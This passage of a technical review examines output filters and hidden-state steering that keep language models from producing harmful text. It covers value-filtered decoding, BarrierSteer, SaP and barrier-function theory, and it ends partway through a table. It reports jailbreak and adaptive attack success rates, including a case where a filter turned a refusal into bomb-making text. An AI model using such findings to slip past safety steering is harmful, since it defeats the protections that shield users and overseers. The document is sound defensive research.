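Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c from data. They take replies known to be safe, record the lowest estimate in each, and choose the highest threshold at which the filter would disturb at most a target share α of them, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe replies and α = 5%, at most 42 may have a lowest estimate below c. The filter then has at most a 5% chance of disturbing a new safe reply from the same source. A less accurate probe requires a lower threshold, which lets more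 unsafe text through.

### Errors in the estimated value

Suppose every estimate is within η of the true value. The threshold rule can then wrongly keep or remove only tokens whose true value is within η of c. Under reweighting with a fixed λ, the errors may shift every token's probability, but Einbinder and colleagues prove that the total shift is at most tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens.

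With the four values 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and η = 0.08, errors cannot change which tokens pass a threshold of 0.5, because no value is within 0.08 of it. Reweighting with λ = 10 can shift by up to 38%. If the threshold is 0.85, however, an error can make the filter reject "fine" and leave only "great", a shift of 67%. Reweighting with λ = 1 never shifts by more than 4% in either case, but it discourages "awful" less. Thresholds are therefore more robust than reweighting only when few likely tokens have values near c.

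Another theorem compares the average true value of the next text under the two rules when errors push every estimate towards the threshold. The average is higher under the threshold rule if that rule's probability of accepting a bad token plus reweighting's probability of drawing a good one is less than 1. In 20 simulated comparisons with a 50-token vocabulary, the threshold rule's average was higher by between 0.04 and 0.25.

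This result applies only when the current value is already below c. In other states the average rule would not intervene at all. The comparison also favours removal even without errors, because the average rule brings the value only up to c, whereas every token that the filter accepts is at c or higher. However, the filter causes a larger KL divergence, which the theorem does not take into account.

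### Results on three sets of prompts

Einbinder and colleagues tested small models from Mistral, Meta and Google on three collections of prompts used in safety research, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. A Llama model judged whether each reply was harmless and whether it was helpful. The results for two of the collections, with up to 40 candidates per token, were as follows:

| Target α | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged |
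|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

Without a filter, 84% of replies to HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of replies to BeaverTails prompts were harmless. The strictest setting, which allowed the filter to disturb at most 5% of safe replies, therefore produced no measurable gain in safety. On BeaverTails, even α = 0.25 produced none. The clear improvements came at α = 0.45 and above, where the filter may disturb nearly half of safe replies or more. The measured disturbance rate followed α closely, so the calibration worked as intended.

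Helpfulness falls partly because of how it was defined. The judge was told to count a reply as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the user asked for help with a crime, so a filter that turns such replies into refusals must lower the score.

Value-filtered decoding stayed much closer to the original replies than three other decoding methods that used the same value estimates. The other methods, two of which approximate exponential reweighting, changed every reply. They could not leave safe replies unchanged, as expected of methods that apply a fixed adjustment at every token. Value-filtered decoding balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the others or somewhat better on two datasets, but had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

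The individual replies show both outcomes. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model began to give them, while the filtered model turned to jewellery appraisal. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined, but the filter rejected a token in that refusal and the new continuation started to describe how to make them, which could not happen with an exact V.

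To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the value estimates, up to twice the standard deviation of the estimates within a reply.

| Prompts | Filter: harmless without noise | Filter: harmless with most noise | Reweighting: harmless without noise | Reweighting: harmless with most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
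| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter gave more harmless replies than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons across all noise levels, which the paper presents as support for its theory. But the filter was already ahead without noise, and its score fell more as noise increased, by an average of 2.7 points versus 1.0 for reweighting. With standard errors of about 2 points per figure, that difference may be due to chance. The reweighting method also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the paper's main comparison. The test shows that the filter is safer at the chosen settings, but not that it is less sensitive to errors.

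### Estimating the risk of a whole reply

The simplest way to estimate the probability that a complete reply is harmful is to sample replies and count the harmful ones, instead of adding up limits for each token. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for turning such counts into confidence limits. If none of n sampled replies is harmful, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Twelve harmless replies give an upper limit of 26%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,700. The method works for any filter because it needs only the finished replies, but each result covers a single prompt.

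Sampling alone gives a lower limit of zero on the risk until it finds a harmful reply. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful replies and add up their exact probabilities, calculating each by multiplying the reply's token probabilities. The total can only understate the risk. They guide the search with a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. For a request for the ingredients of an explosive, sampling from a small Llama model at temperature 1 found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The search, using the same budget of 1,000 tokens, showed that the risk was at least 0.00004%. The true risk could lie anywhere between these limits, which are five orders of magnitude apart. The test for harm was also crude, since it counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names.

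*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harmful replies instead of setting a strict limit on it. The method steers the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, samples from this altered model, and weights each reply by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the altered one. A harmful reply that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of a reply. When harmful replies are rare, this takes far fewer samples than sampling from the original model.

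For short replies, the probability of a safe reply can be bounded from both above and below. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished text and classifies each completed reply. If the safe replies found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unsafe ones 10%, the true probability of a safe reply is between 70% and 90%. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that the method of Nazeri and colleagues can prove that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe.

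In their toxicity test, a reply fails if a classifier gives it, or any earlier part of it, a toxicity of 0.5 or more. Failing is almost exactly the same as leaving the safe set of the barrier h = 0.5 − toxicity. On 300 deliberately difficult prompts, with replies of up to 32 tokens, the average probability of staying in the safe set was between 68% and 91% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and between 2% and 24% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each prompt took about two minutes.

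These figures are for the unmodified models at temperature 1. Assessing a filter the same way would require running the search on the filtered distribution Q, which means scoring the candidate tokens for every text the search extends. The number of texts to extend also grows quickly with reply length, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer replies to future work.

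## Correcting the model's hidden state at each token

The filters described so far act on the model's output, whereas *BarrierSteer* acts on its hidden state. At each token, it changes the hidden state at layer 20 if a learned barrier classifies that state as unsafe. The remaining layers then compute the token probabilities from the result. One correction can shift the probability of every token in the vocabulary without scoring any candidates. A team in Singapore and the United States released the method in February 2026 and revised the paper in May.

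The closest earlier method is SaP (Safety Polytope), from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). SaP learns a set of linear inequalities on features of the hidden state, so the safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. When a hidden state falls outside this region, SaP searches for a nearby state inside it with 100 steps of gradient descent. BarrierSteer defines the safe region with neural networks instead of linear inequalities, and computes the corrected state with a formula instead of a search.

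### Training the barriers

The team ran each model on adversarial prompts, used a classifier to judge each reply, and gave every hidden state its reply's label. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The share labelled unsafe was 54% for Ministral-8B but under 4% for Llama-2-7B.

Write z for a hidden state. By default, four networks b₁ to b₄ each map z to a number, and z counts as safe only if all four numbers are at least zero. The training loss has a part for safe states and a part for unsafe ones:

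loss = sum over safe z of (sum over k of max(0, −bₖ(z))) + λ × sum over unsafe z of max(0, minₖ bₖ(z) + ε).

A safe state adds to the loss for every barrier that is negative. An unsafe state adds to the loss unless at least one barrier is at −ε or lower. Suppose the four barrier values are 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and ε is 0.5. If the state is safe, its loss is 0.2. If it is unsafe, its loss is 0.3λ, because the lowest value is 0.3 above −ε.

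This loss determines the sign of a barrier much better than its size, because a safe state has zero loss at both b = 0 and b = 100. For comparison, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes SaP's loss as requiring the same margin on both sides of the boundary.

Mixed labels make the size even less informative. Take the earlier example of 400 replies with the same opening, 300 of them unsafe. If m is the lowest barrier value for that opening, and lies between −ε and 0, the loss on these states is

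100 × (−m) + 300λ × (m + ε).

With λ = 1, this quantity is smallest at m = −ε. If only 100 of the 400 replies were unsafe, it would be smallest at m = 0. The ideal barrier value therefore jumps from 0 to −ε when the unsafe share passes one half, whereas an estimated probability would change gradually. The correction rule multiplies the barrier value by α, so the size of a correction may be a poor measure of how dangerous the text is.

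### From several barriers to one correction

A separate condition for each barrier would require solving a quadratic program at every token. BarrierSteer's default version merges the barriers first, using the log-sum-exp formula:

B(z) = −(1/κ) × ln(sum over k of exp(−κbₖ(z))).

B smoothly approximates the lowest barrier value and is always below it, by at most ln(K)/κ for K barriers. With four barriers and κ = 100, the team's setting for its main tests, the gap is at most 0.014. For the four values above, B is almost exactly −0.2 at κ = 100 but −1.26 at κ = 1. If B is at least zero, so is every bₖ, but B can be negative even when none of them is.

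Let z₀ be the hidden state at the previous token, after any correction, and z₁ the state the model has just computed. The model's own step is u₀ = z₁ − z₀. If every barrier is at least zero at z₁, BarrierSteer does nothing. Otherwise it looks for the step u closest to u₀ that satisfies

g · u ≥ −αB(z₀),

where g is the gradient of B at z₀, the direction in which B rises fastest.

Write u = u₀ + w, where w is the correction. The condition becomes g · w ≥ s, with the shortfall s = −αB(z₀) − g · u₀. If s is zero or negative, no correction is necessary. If s is positive, w must have a length of at least s/‖g‖, because g · w can never exceed the product of the two lengths. The shortest possible w points along g:

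w = (s/‖g‖²) × g.

This example uses two coordinates, though real hidden states have thousands. The single barrier is b(x, y) = 3 − x − 2y, whose gradient is (−1, −2) everywhere. The previous state is (1, 2), where b = −2. The model's proposed state is (2, 2.5), a step of (1, 0.5) that changes b by −2, to −4.

With α = 0.5, b must rise by 1, so the shortfall is 3. The correction is 3/5 × (−1, −2) = (−0.6, −1.2), which gives the state (1.4, 1.3) with b = −1. With α = 1, the corrected state is (1.2, 0.9), on the edge of the safe set. With α = 0.1, the value the team seems to have used for three of its four models, the corrected state is (1.56, 1.62) with b = −1.8. This correction undoes the model's move away from the safe set but leaves the state well outside it.

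A neural barrier is curved, but the formula uses its slope at only one point, so a text can leave the safe set despite the correction. Take b(x, y) = 4 − x² − y², which is positive inside a circle of radius 2. The previous state is (1, 1), where b = 2, and the model proposes (2, 2), where b = −4. With α = 1, the formula should place the new state on the circle, where b = 0. It instead gives (1.5, 1.5), where b = −0.5, because b falls faster further out than it does at (1, 1).

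*ODESteer*, which also applies barrier functions to activations, criticises this reliance on a single step. It treats the usual addition of a steering vector as a rough approximation to the solution of a differential equation, and instead follows the barrier's gradient along a path. In the circular example, a controller could recompute the slope after each small move and stop when b reaches zero, though this would take more time per token.

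### The hidden state does not move freely

The derivation assumes that the next hidden state equals the previous one plus u, and that the controller can choose any u. In a language model, however, the layer-20 state at a new token depends on the sampled token and, through attention, on all the text before it. An observer can calculate the difference between two consecutive states afterwards, but the model does not produce the next state by adding that difference to the previous one.

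A correction at layer 20 changes the states of the layers above it and, through them, the next-token probabilities. When the model processes the sampled token, it computes the new layer-20 state from the layers below, which the correction does not change. The correction can therefore affect later layer-20 states only by changing which tokens are sampled.

BarrierSteer can still make the vectors it writes into layer 20 obey the barrier condition, because it overwrites the model's vector whenever necessary. But it has to make the full correction again at each token, and the correction needed may grow if the text continues in a harmful direction. A controller that can overwrite the vector doesn't need a limit on how fast the barrier may fall, since it could write a safe vector every time.

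A token filter may find no allowed token, but because the controller is free to choose any correction u, some u satisfies the linear condition whenever the gradient is not zero. The drawback is that the controller can set the hidden state to a vector that the model would never have produced itself, and the condition does not account for how the upper layers will process it.

### What Theorem 1 proves

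The February version of Theorem 1 stated that a hidden state that starts in the safe set stays there for all time, and it described this as a safety guarantee for language models. The May version is narrower. It concerns one update, assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the simple model of the hidden state's motion is accurate, and concludes that

B(new) ≥ e^(−α) × B(old).

For an unsafe state, where B is negative, this means that the shortfall shrinks by at least that factor.

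The proof assumes the correction acts continuously, but the program computes u once and takes the whole step, like the earlier controller that held its input fixed for a second. For a linear barrier, the factor is 1 − α instead of e^(−α), a small difference at α = 0.1. For a curved barrier, the bound can fail. In the circular example, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.74, but the actual value was −0.5.

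Even an exact version of the theorem would apply only to the learned barrier. In its May appendix, the team states that the method gives no worst-case guarantee and that one step may not bring the state into the safe set. It also acknowledges that a hidden state can satisfy every barrier while the later layers still produce harmful text. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations calls *BarrierSteer* a principled approach to "enforcing safety guarantees", while the later one, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the guarantees conditional on the barriers "capturing the intended safety property", which has to be tested empirically.

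### Attacks on four models

The team used HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests with standard attack methods. It trained the barriers on 320 requests and tested them on the other 80, using nine attacks that do not adapt to the defence. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. The reminder is a simple defence that adds sentences to the prompt asking the model to answer responsibly.

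| Model | No defence | Reminder | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 12.89 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 20.25 | 23.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 3.22 | 6.88 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 9.08 | 5.35 | 0.66 |

These are large reductions on requests that the barriers had not seen in training. However, the same classifier labelled the training replies and graded the test replies, so a barrier may have partly learned that classifier's quirks. A nonsensical reply also counts as a failed attack.

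The averages hide differences between training runs. On Ministral-8B, the AutoDAN attack succeeded 6.50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.53 percentage points over five runs. Those two figures are possible only if it failed completely in four runs and succeeded 32.5% of the time in the fifth. The overall average of 0.83% likewise comes from one run at about 4.2% and four at zero. An operator who trains the barriers once would need a test that includes AutoDAN to know which outcome they got.

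An adaptive attack searches for prompts that work while the defence is running. On Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 74% to 19.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time, although none of the nine fixed attacks did. Gemma-2-9B's perfect score against fixed attacks in the table was therefore a poor guide to how well the defence would resist an adaptive one.

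### The price of stronger steering

BarrierSteer's effect on ordinary use depends heavily on α. The team measured this effect on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and harmless XSTest prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. All figures are percentages.

| Model | α | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
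|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 33.8 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 34.2 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.01 | 8.6 | 61.3 | 15.5 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 10.3 |
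| Ministral-8B | 1 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 43.6 | 46.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 46.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 66.5 | 45.9 | 11.4 |
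| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

The paper gives α = 0.01 for its main results, but only Qwen's figures match the rows for that value. The figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the rows for α = 0.1. The difference matters because at α = 0.01 adaptive attacks still succeed 61% of the time on Ministral and 73% on Gemma.

The useful range of α is narrow on Ministral. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts GSM8K accuracy from 62.6% to 10.3% and more than triples the share of harmless prompts refused. GSM8K accuracy at 0.2 also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. On Gemma, stronger steering does not reliably help. Adaptive attacks succeed more often at α = 1 than at 0.1, though the result at 0.1 varies by 23 points between runs.

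The team's claim that BarrierSteer preserves the model's utility is fair for Gemma. Unsteered Gemma scores 71.9% on MMLU and 74.2% on GSM8K, and with steering at α = 0.1 it loses almost nothing on either. It also stays within about one point of its original scores on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and graduate-level science. However, these tests mostly show that the barriers seldom interfere with ordinary questions, and they provide little evidence about the quality of the text when a correction does occur.

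The claim doesn't hold for Qwen on mathematics, where GSM8K accuracy falls from 24.94% to 12.95% at the main setting. Steering may not be the whole cause. Accuracy is 13.03% even at α = 0.001, and SaP and two methods that use a fixed steering direction all score between 12.4% and 13.1%. Because these different interventions lead to nearly the same loss, some shared feature of the test set-up may be responsible. Running Qwen through the same code with the correction switched off would show whether it is.

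### How fair the comparison with SaP is

In SaP's own paper, Chen and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of attacks on Ministral-8B from 55.77% to 3.25%, whereas the rate in BarrierSteer's rerun was 23.91%. Part of the gap probably comes from BarrierSteer's stricter test, which uses separate sets of harmful requests for training and testing. Chen and colleagues instead split the attack prompts between training and testing, and trained on the three most effective attacks for each model.

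The settings also differ. Chen and colleagues tuned SaP's penalty for unsafe states to 0.25 for Ministral, 4 for Llama and 10 for Qwen, while the rerun used 2 for all of them. The BarrierSteer team varied the penalty from 1 to 20, but only on Gemma, which Chen and colleagues had not tested. Attack success stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%.

SaP applies its linear inequalities to 16,384 features that a nonlinear layer computes from the hidden state, so each inequality is in effect a shallow neural network. BarrierSteer therefore overstates the contrast when it attributes its advantage to its barriers being nonlinear and SaP's being linear.

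Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary neural classifier steered worse than SaP. On Ministral, the classifier was slightly more accurate (92.9% against 90.8%), but when they steered with it, GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for effective strings, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 2% under SaP. Gradient size is one plausible reason that neural barriers fail here but succeed in BarrierSteer, though neither paper tests this. A very confident classifier often has a nearly flat output, so 100 gradient steps of fixed size may barely move the state. BarrierSteer's formula divides by the squared length of the gradient, so a flatter barrier leads to a longer correction.

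The direction of the correction seems to matter. On Gemma, BarrierSteer tested variants that used its barriers only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed change. Attack success was 18.17% when the change added a fixed vector and 12.50% when it removed a fixed direction, compared with 0.00% for the full method.

A simpler response to an alarm is to refuse. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the next token with "Sorry" whenever SaP's polytope flagged the hidden state. On Ministral, this reduced average attack success to about 0.2%, lower than with SaP's steering, but false alarms cut MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%. On Llama-2-7B, refusal also reduced attack success more than steering did, and MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point. Steering is therefore most useful when the detector raises many false alarms, since a small unnecessary correction may do no harm.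 However, Chen and colleagues also found that SaP's steering made Ministral's replies incoherent under many attacks, even though its MMLU accuracy stayed at 63.3%.

BarrierSteer's speed advantage over SaP is much clearer. In the February tests, the log-sum-exp version took 6.08 milliseconds per correction and SaP took 190.67. In the May measurements, the log-sum-exp version took 2.40 milliseconds. Complete replies to a set of direct harmful requests took 35.3 seconds with the unmodified Qwen model, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP, so BarrierSteer added about 12% to the time for a whole reply.

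### Fourteen barriers at once

Separate barriers would let an operator add protection against a new kind of harm without retraining the existing ones. To test this, the team trained one barrier for each of 14 categories in WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful prompts, and combined them on Qwen2-1.5B. It compared three methods: correcting only for the two most violated barriers, solving the quadratic program with all 14, and merging them by log-sum-exp with κ = 0.01. It repeated the test with *linear probes*, barriers that are a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant.

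| Combination | Harmful replies, neural barriers | Harmful replies, linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% |
| Quadratic program | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Log-sum-exp, κ = 0.01 | 0.86% | 2.89% |

The unmodified model gave harmful replies to 22.77% of the 1,120 test prompts. Neural barriers did better than linear probes under every rule, which is more direct evidence for nonlinear barriers than the comparison with SaP. The choice of rule made a larger difference, since linear probes with log-sum-exp beat neural barriers when only the two most violated barriers were used.

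Each barrier was named for one category of harm but affected many others. Each category supplied one fourteenth of the prompts, so a barrier that affected only its own category could have lowered the overall rate by at most 7.1 points, to 15.6%. Used alone, each barrier lowered it to between 2.95% and 6.61%, with the defamation barrier lowering it most. The barriers may have learned a general notion of harm, or the strong setting of α = 1 may have disrupted many replies whatever their subject. The same setting made this model refuse most of the harmless XSTest prompts.

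The result for log-sum-exp also depends on κ. With 14 barriers, B can be as much as ln(14)/κ below the lowest barrier. If all 14 barriers are zero, B is −ln(14)/κ.

| κ | B when all 14 barriers are zero | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −264 | 0.86% |
| 0.1 | −26 | 0.89% |
| 1 | −2.6 | 4.26% |
| 10 | −0.26 | 8.48% |
| 50 | −0.05 | 7.59% |

The team attributes the good results at small κ to the correction taking more of the barriers into account. Its direction does become nearly an average of all 14 gradients, but its size changes too. At α = 1 the correction is meant to raise B to zero in one step, and at κ = 0.01 a state on the edge of all 14 safe sets has B ≈ −264. Unless the barriers' values normally run into the hundreds, this correction is enormous, and hardly any state is in the safe set B ≥ 0, to which Theorem 1 applies.

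A test on Gemma with only four barriers suggests that such a push can make the model less accurate. At α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 44.3%, although B was then at most 1.4 below the lowest barrier. Repeating the 14-barrier test with ln(14)/κ added back to B would separate the two explanations, because it would remove the extra push but keep the averaged direction. The original 14-barrier test counted only harmful replies, so it can't distinguish a model that answers safely from one that no longer answers sensibly.

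## Steering the first token through the layers

BarrierSteer corrects one layer once per token, so each time step is a token. The time steps can instead be the layers the model passes through while computing a single token. A controller acting between the first layer and the last could make an unwanted token unlikely before the model computes any probabilities. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, worked out what a barrier function requires in this setting.

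### Layers as moments in time

Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives. Euler's method solves differential equations numerically in a similar way, by repeatedly adding a small step in the current direction of motion. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its own size reaches 0.368 after one unit of time. Euler's method gives 0.25 with two steps, 0.349 with ten and 0.366 with a hundred. If a network has many layers and each makes a small change, a differential equation may describe it well, with depth in place of time.

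*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) applies this idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It treats the hidden states as particles, which lie on a sphere because normalisation rescales the vectors. Attention makes each particle's motion depend on the others.

It is uncertain how well this describes a trained model. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that existing proofs for trained weights either assume the weights vary smoothly with depth or add a training penalty for weights that change too fast. Ordinary language models are trained without this penalty.

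In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how hidden states change across the layers of trained models. The average update in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, as Euler steps would. But neighbouring updates had little correlation, whereas on a smooth path they would point in nearly the same direction. The first and last layers also turned the hidden state by almost 90 degrees. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably make similar, noisy corrections whose errors average out, though they can't rule out other explanations.

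*Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) gives the continuous model some support. In a simplified transformer, the layer-by-layer model has the same kinds of equilibria as the continuous one. This result describes where the hidden states settle after very many layers, but a barrier also has to hold at every moment before then.

### A first token that the controller can move

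Silvestre and colleagues place the hidden states on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and put one extra token in front of the prompt. The controller can move this token's hidden state in any direction along the ellipsoid, and the input u is the velocity of that hidden state. All other hidden states follow the model's own dynamics. The extra token is similar to a safety prefix, a fixed piece of text placed before a prompt, except that it changes from layer to layer.

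In most language models, each token can use only the tokens before it, so the first token is the only one that all the others can use. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report that in simplified models of this kind, the first token determines where all the others end up. They also fed the output of GPT-2 XL back into its first layer, and after four passes a whole sentence had turned into repetitions of "The". Ordinary generation uses only one pass per token. The words in their example still differed from one another after one pass, so the first token's influence may be much weaker in practice.

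The barrier depends on the last token's hidden state, because the model predicts the next token from it:

h = threshold − toxicity of the text with the predicted next token added.

The theory requires a toxicity score with two continuous derivatives. A score based on a single predicted token doesn't have them, since it stays constant while the prediction is the same and jumps when the prediction changes. Silvestre and colleagues propose replacing such a score with a smooth approximation but don't construct one. The probability-weighted average toxicity over all possible next tokens would be one candidate.

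### Why the input acts through the second derivative

Moving the first token has no immediate effect on h, because h depends only on the last token. But it changes what the last token receives through attention, which changes the last token's velocity and so the rate at which h changes. The input u therefore appears only in the second derivative of h. The ordinary barrier condition limits the first derivative, so the controller can't enforce that condition directly.

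The same problem arises with cars if the barrier depends only on the gap, as in h = D − 5. The barrier's rate of change is then the difference between the two cars' speeds, and braking affects it only as the following car slows down. The earlier barrier, D − 1.8v, included the following car's speed, so braking changed its rate of change at once.

A *second-order control barrier function* handles this with an additional quantity:

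q = (rate of change of h) + α(h).

When q is at least zero, h satisfies the ordinary condition. The controller therefore treats q as a second barrier and chooses u so that

rate of change of q ≥ −α₂(q),

where α₂ is another increasing function that is zero at zero. If h and q both start at zero or above, this keeps q from becoming negative, which in turn keeps h from becoming negative.

Suppose the gap is 105 metres, so h = 100, and the following car is closing at 8 metres per second on a car with a steady speed. With α(h) = 0.1h, q is −8 + 10 = 2. If the following car has acceleration a, q changes at a rate of −a − 0.8. With α₂(q) = 0.1q, this rate must be at least −0.2, so the following car has to brake at 0.6 metres per second squared or more. At a gap of 75 metres, q is −8 + 7 = −1. The guarantee doesn't cover this starting point because the car is approaching too fast, even though the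 gap is far above 5 metres. A text can fail the starting condition in the same way if its toxicity score begins below the threshold but rises too quickly in the first layers.

### The theorem and its two assumptions

The main theorem of Silvestre and colleagues states that h is a second-order control barrier function under two assumptions:

1. At the edge of the safe set and just outside it, some small change in the last token's hidden state changes the toxicity score.
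2. Throughout the region under study, small movements of the first token can change the last token's velocity in any direction.

Here the safe set contains only states where h and the initial value of q are both at least zero. The first assumption can fail deeper inside this set. Where the toxicity score is locally flat, the input has no immediate effect on q, but h isn't changing either, so q = α(h) is positive. A steep enough α₂ then permits whatever the model does.

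For the second assumption, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues prove that at any one state and depth, the controller has this freedom for almost every choice of attention weights. The exceptions have zero volume, just as the single point 0 has zero length on the real line. In a corollary, they conclude that h is a second-order barrier for almost every choice of weights, and they repeat this as the paper's key result.

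This doesn't certify any particular trained model. Training doesn't pick weights at random, and Singh and colleagues point out that the exceptional weights may differ from state to state. A model passes through many states, so its weights could be exceptional at some of them.

Every model has states where the second assumption fails. With all other tokens fixed, the first token's push on the last token in any given direction must reach a maximum somewhere on the ellipsoid. The push has zero slope there, so small movements of the first token can't immediately change it. Some of these states are inside the safe set. When the last token is where the toxicity score is lowest, h isn't changing and q = α(h), so the state is in the safe set wherever the first token is. The theorem therefore needs a smaller region than the one in its statement.

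Even where the assumption holds, the controller may have very little influence. With one attention mechanism per layer, the effect of moving the first token is roughly proportional to the last token's attention to it. If this attention falls from 10% to 0.1%, the required input u becomes about 100 times as large, and Silvestre and colleagues put no limit on u.

They also leave the design of a controller outside the paper's scope and run no experiments, so their abstract's suggestion that the approach could ensure safe outputs "without significantly affecting the original model's behavior" is untested. Liu and colleagues found that about 0.4% of tokens barely changed in the middle layers, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion, because a trained model has adapted to a first token that barely changes and may work badly if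 a controller keeps changing it.

### A penalty that grows without limit

In October 2026, Singh and colleagues extended this work with a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches a chosen margin ε. One version is

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 0.69 at h = 0.2, 2.40 at h = 0.11 and 4.62 at h = 0.101. A trajectory that starts above the margin can't reach it as long as the penalty stays finite.

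The controller must reduce the penalty whenever h is below a target h_c, which is larger than ε:

rate of change of V ≤ −β × (V(h) − V(h_c)),

where β sets the speed of recovery. A target is necessary because toxicity can't be negative, so h can never exceed the toxicity threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, V is always at least 0.22, and no controller could keep driving it towards zero.

Under this condition, V can never exceed the larger of its starting value and V(h_c). Since V falls as h rises, this gives a floor:

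h ≥ min(h at the start, h_c).

With a target of 0.3, a trajectory that starts at 0.45 stays at 0.3 or above, and one that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2. With β = 2, the second trajectory must also rise to at least 0.279 after one unit of time.

Because the input still acts only through the second derivative, the controller can't correct the initial rate of change of h. If h starts at 0.2, it must already be rising at a rate of at least 0.115, but if it starts at 0.4, it can be falling at a rate of up to 0.283. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that fail this test. It also applies only while the hidden states remain in a region where the first token can influence h, and the paper doesn't prove that they stay there.

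### Two tokens on a circle

Singh and colleagues simulate two tokens on a circle with a single attention mechanism. The toxicity score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the text counts as safe when this angle is at most 60 degrees. The margin of 0.1 corresponds to 53 degrees and the target of 0.3 to 37 degrees. The first token stays still unless the filter moves it.

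The nominal test had 150 trials, and the tests with disturbances had 40 at each strength. Each disturbance was an error in the input, chosen to do as much harm as possible.

| Measure | Second-order barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to h = 0 | 0.080 | 0.340 |
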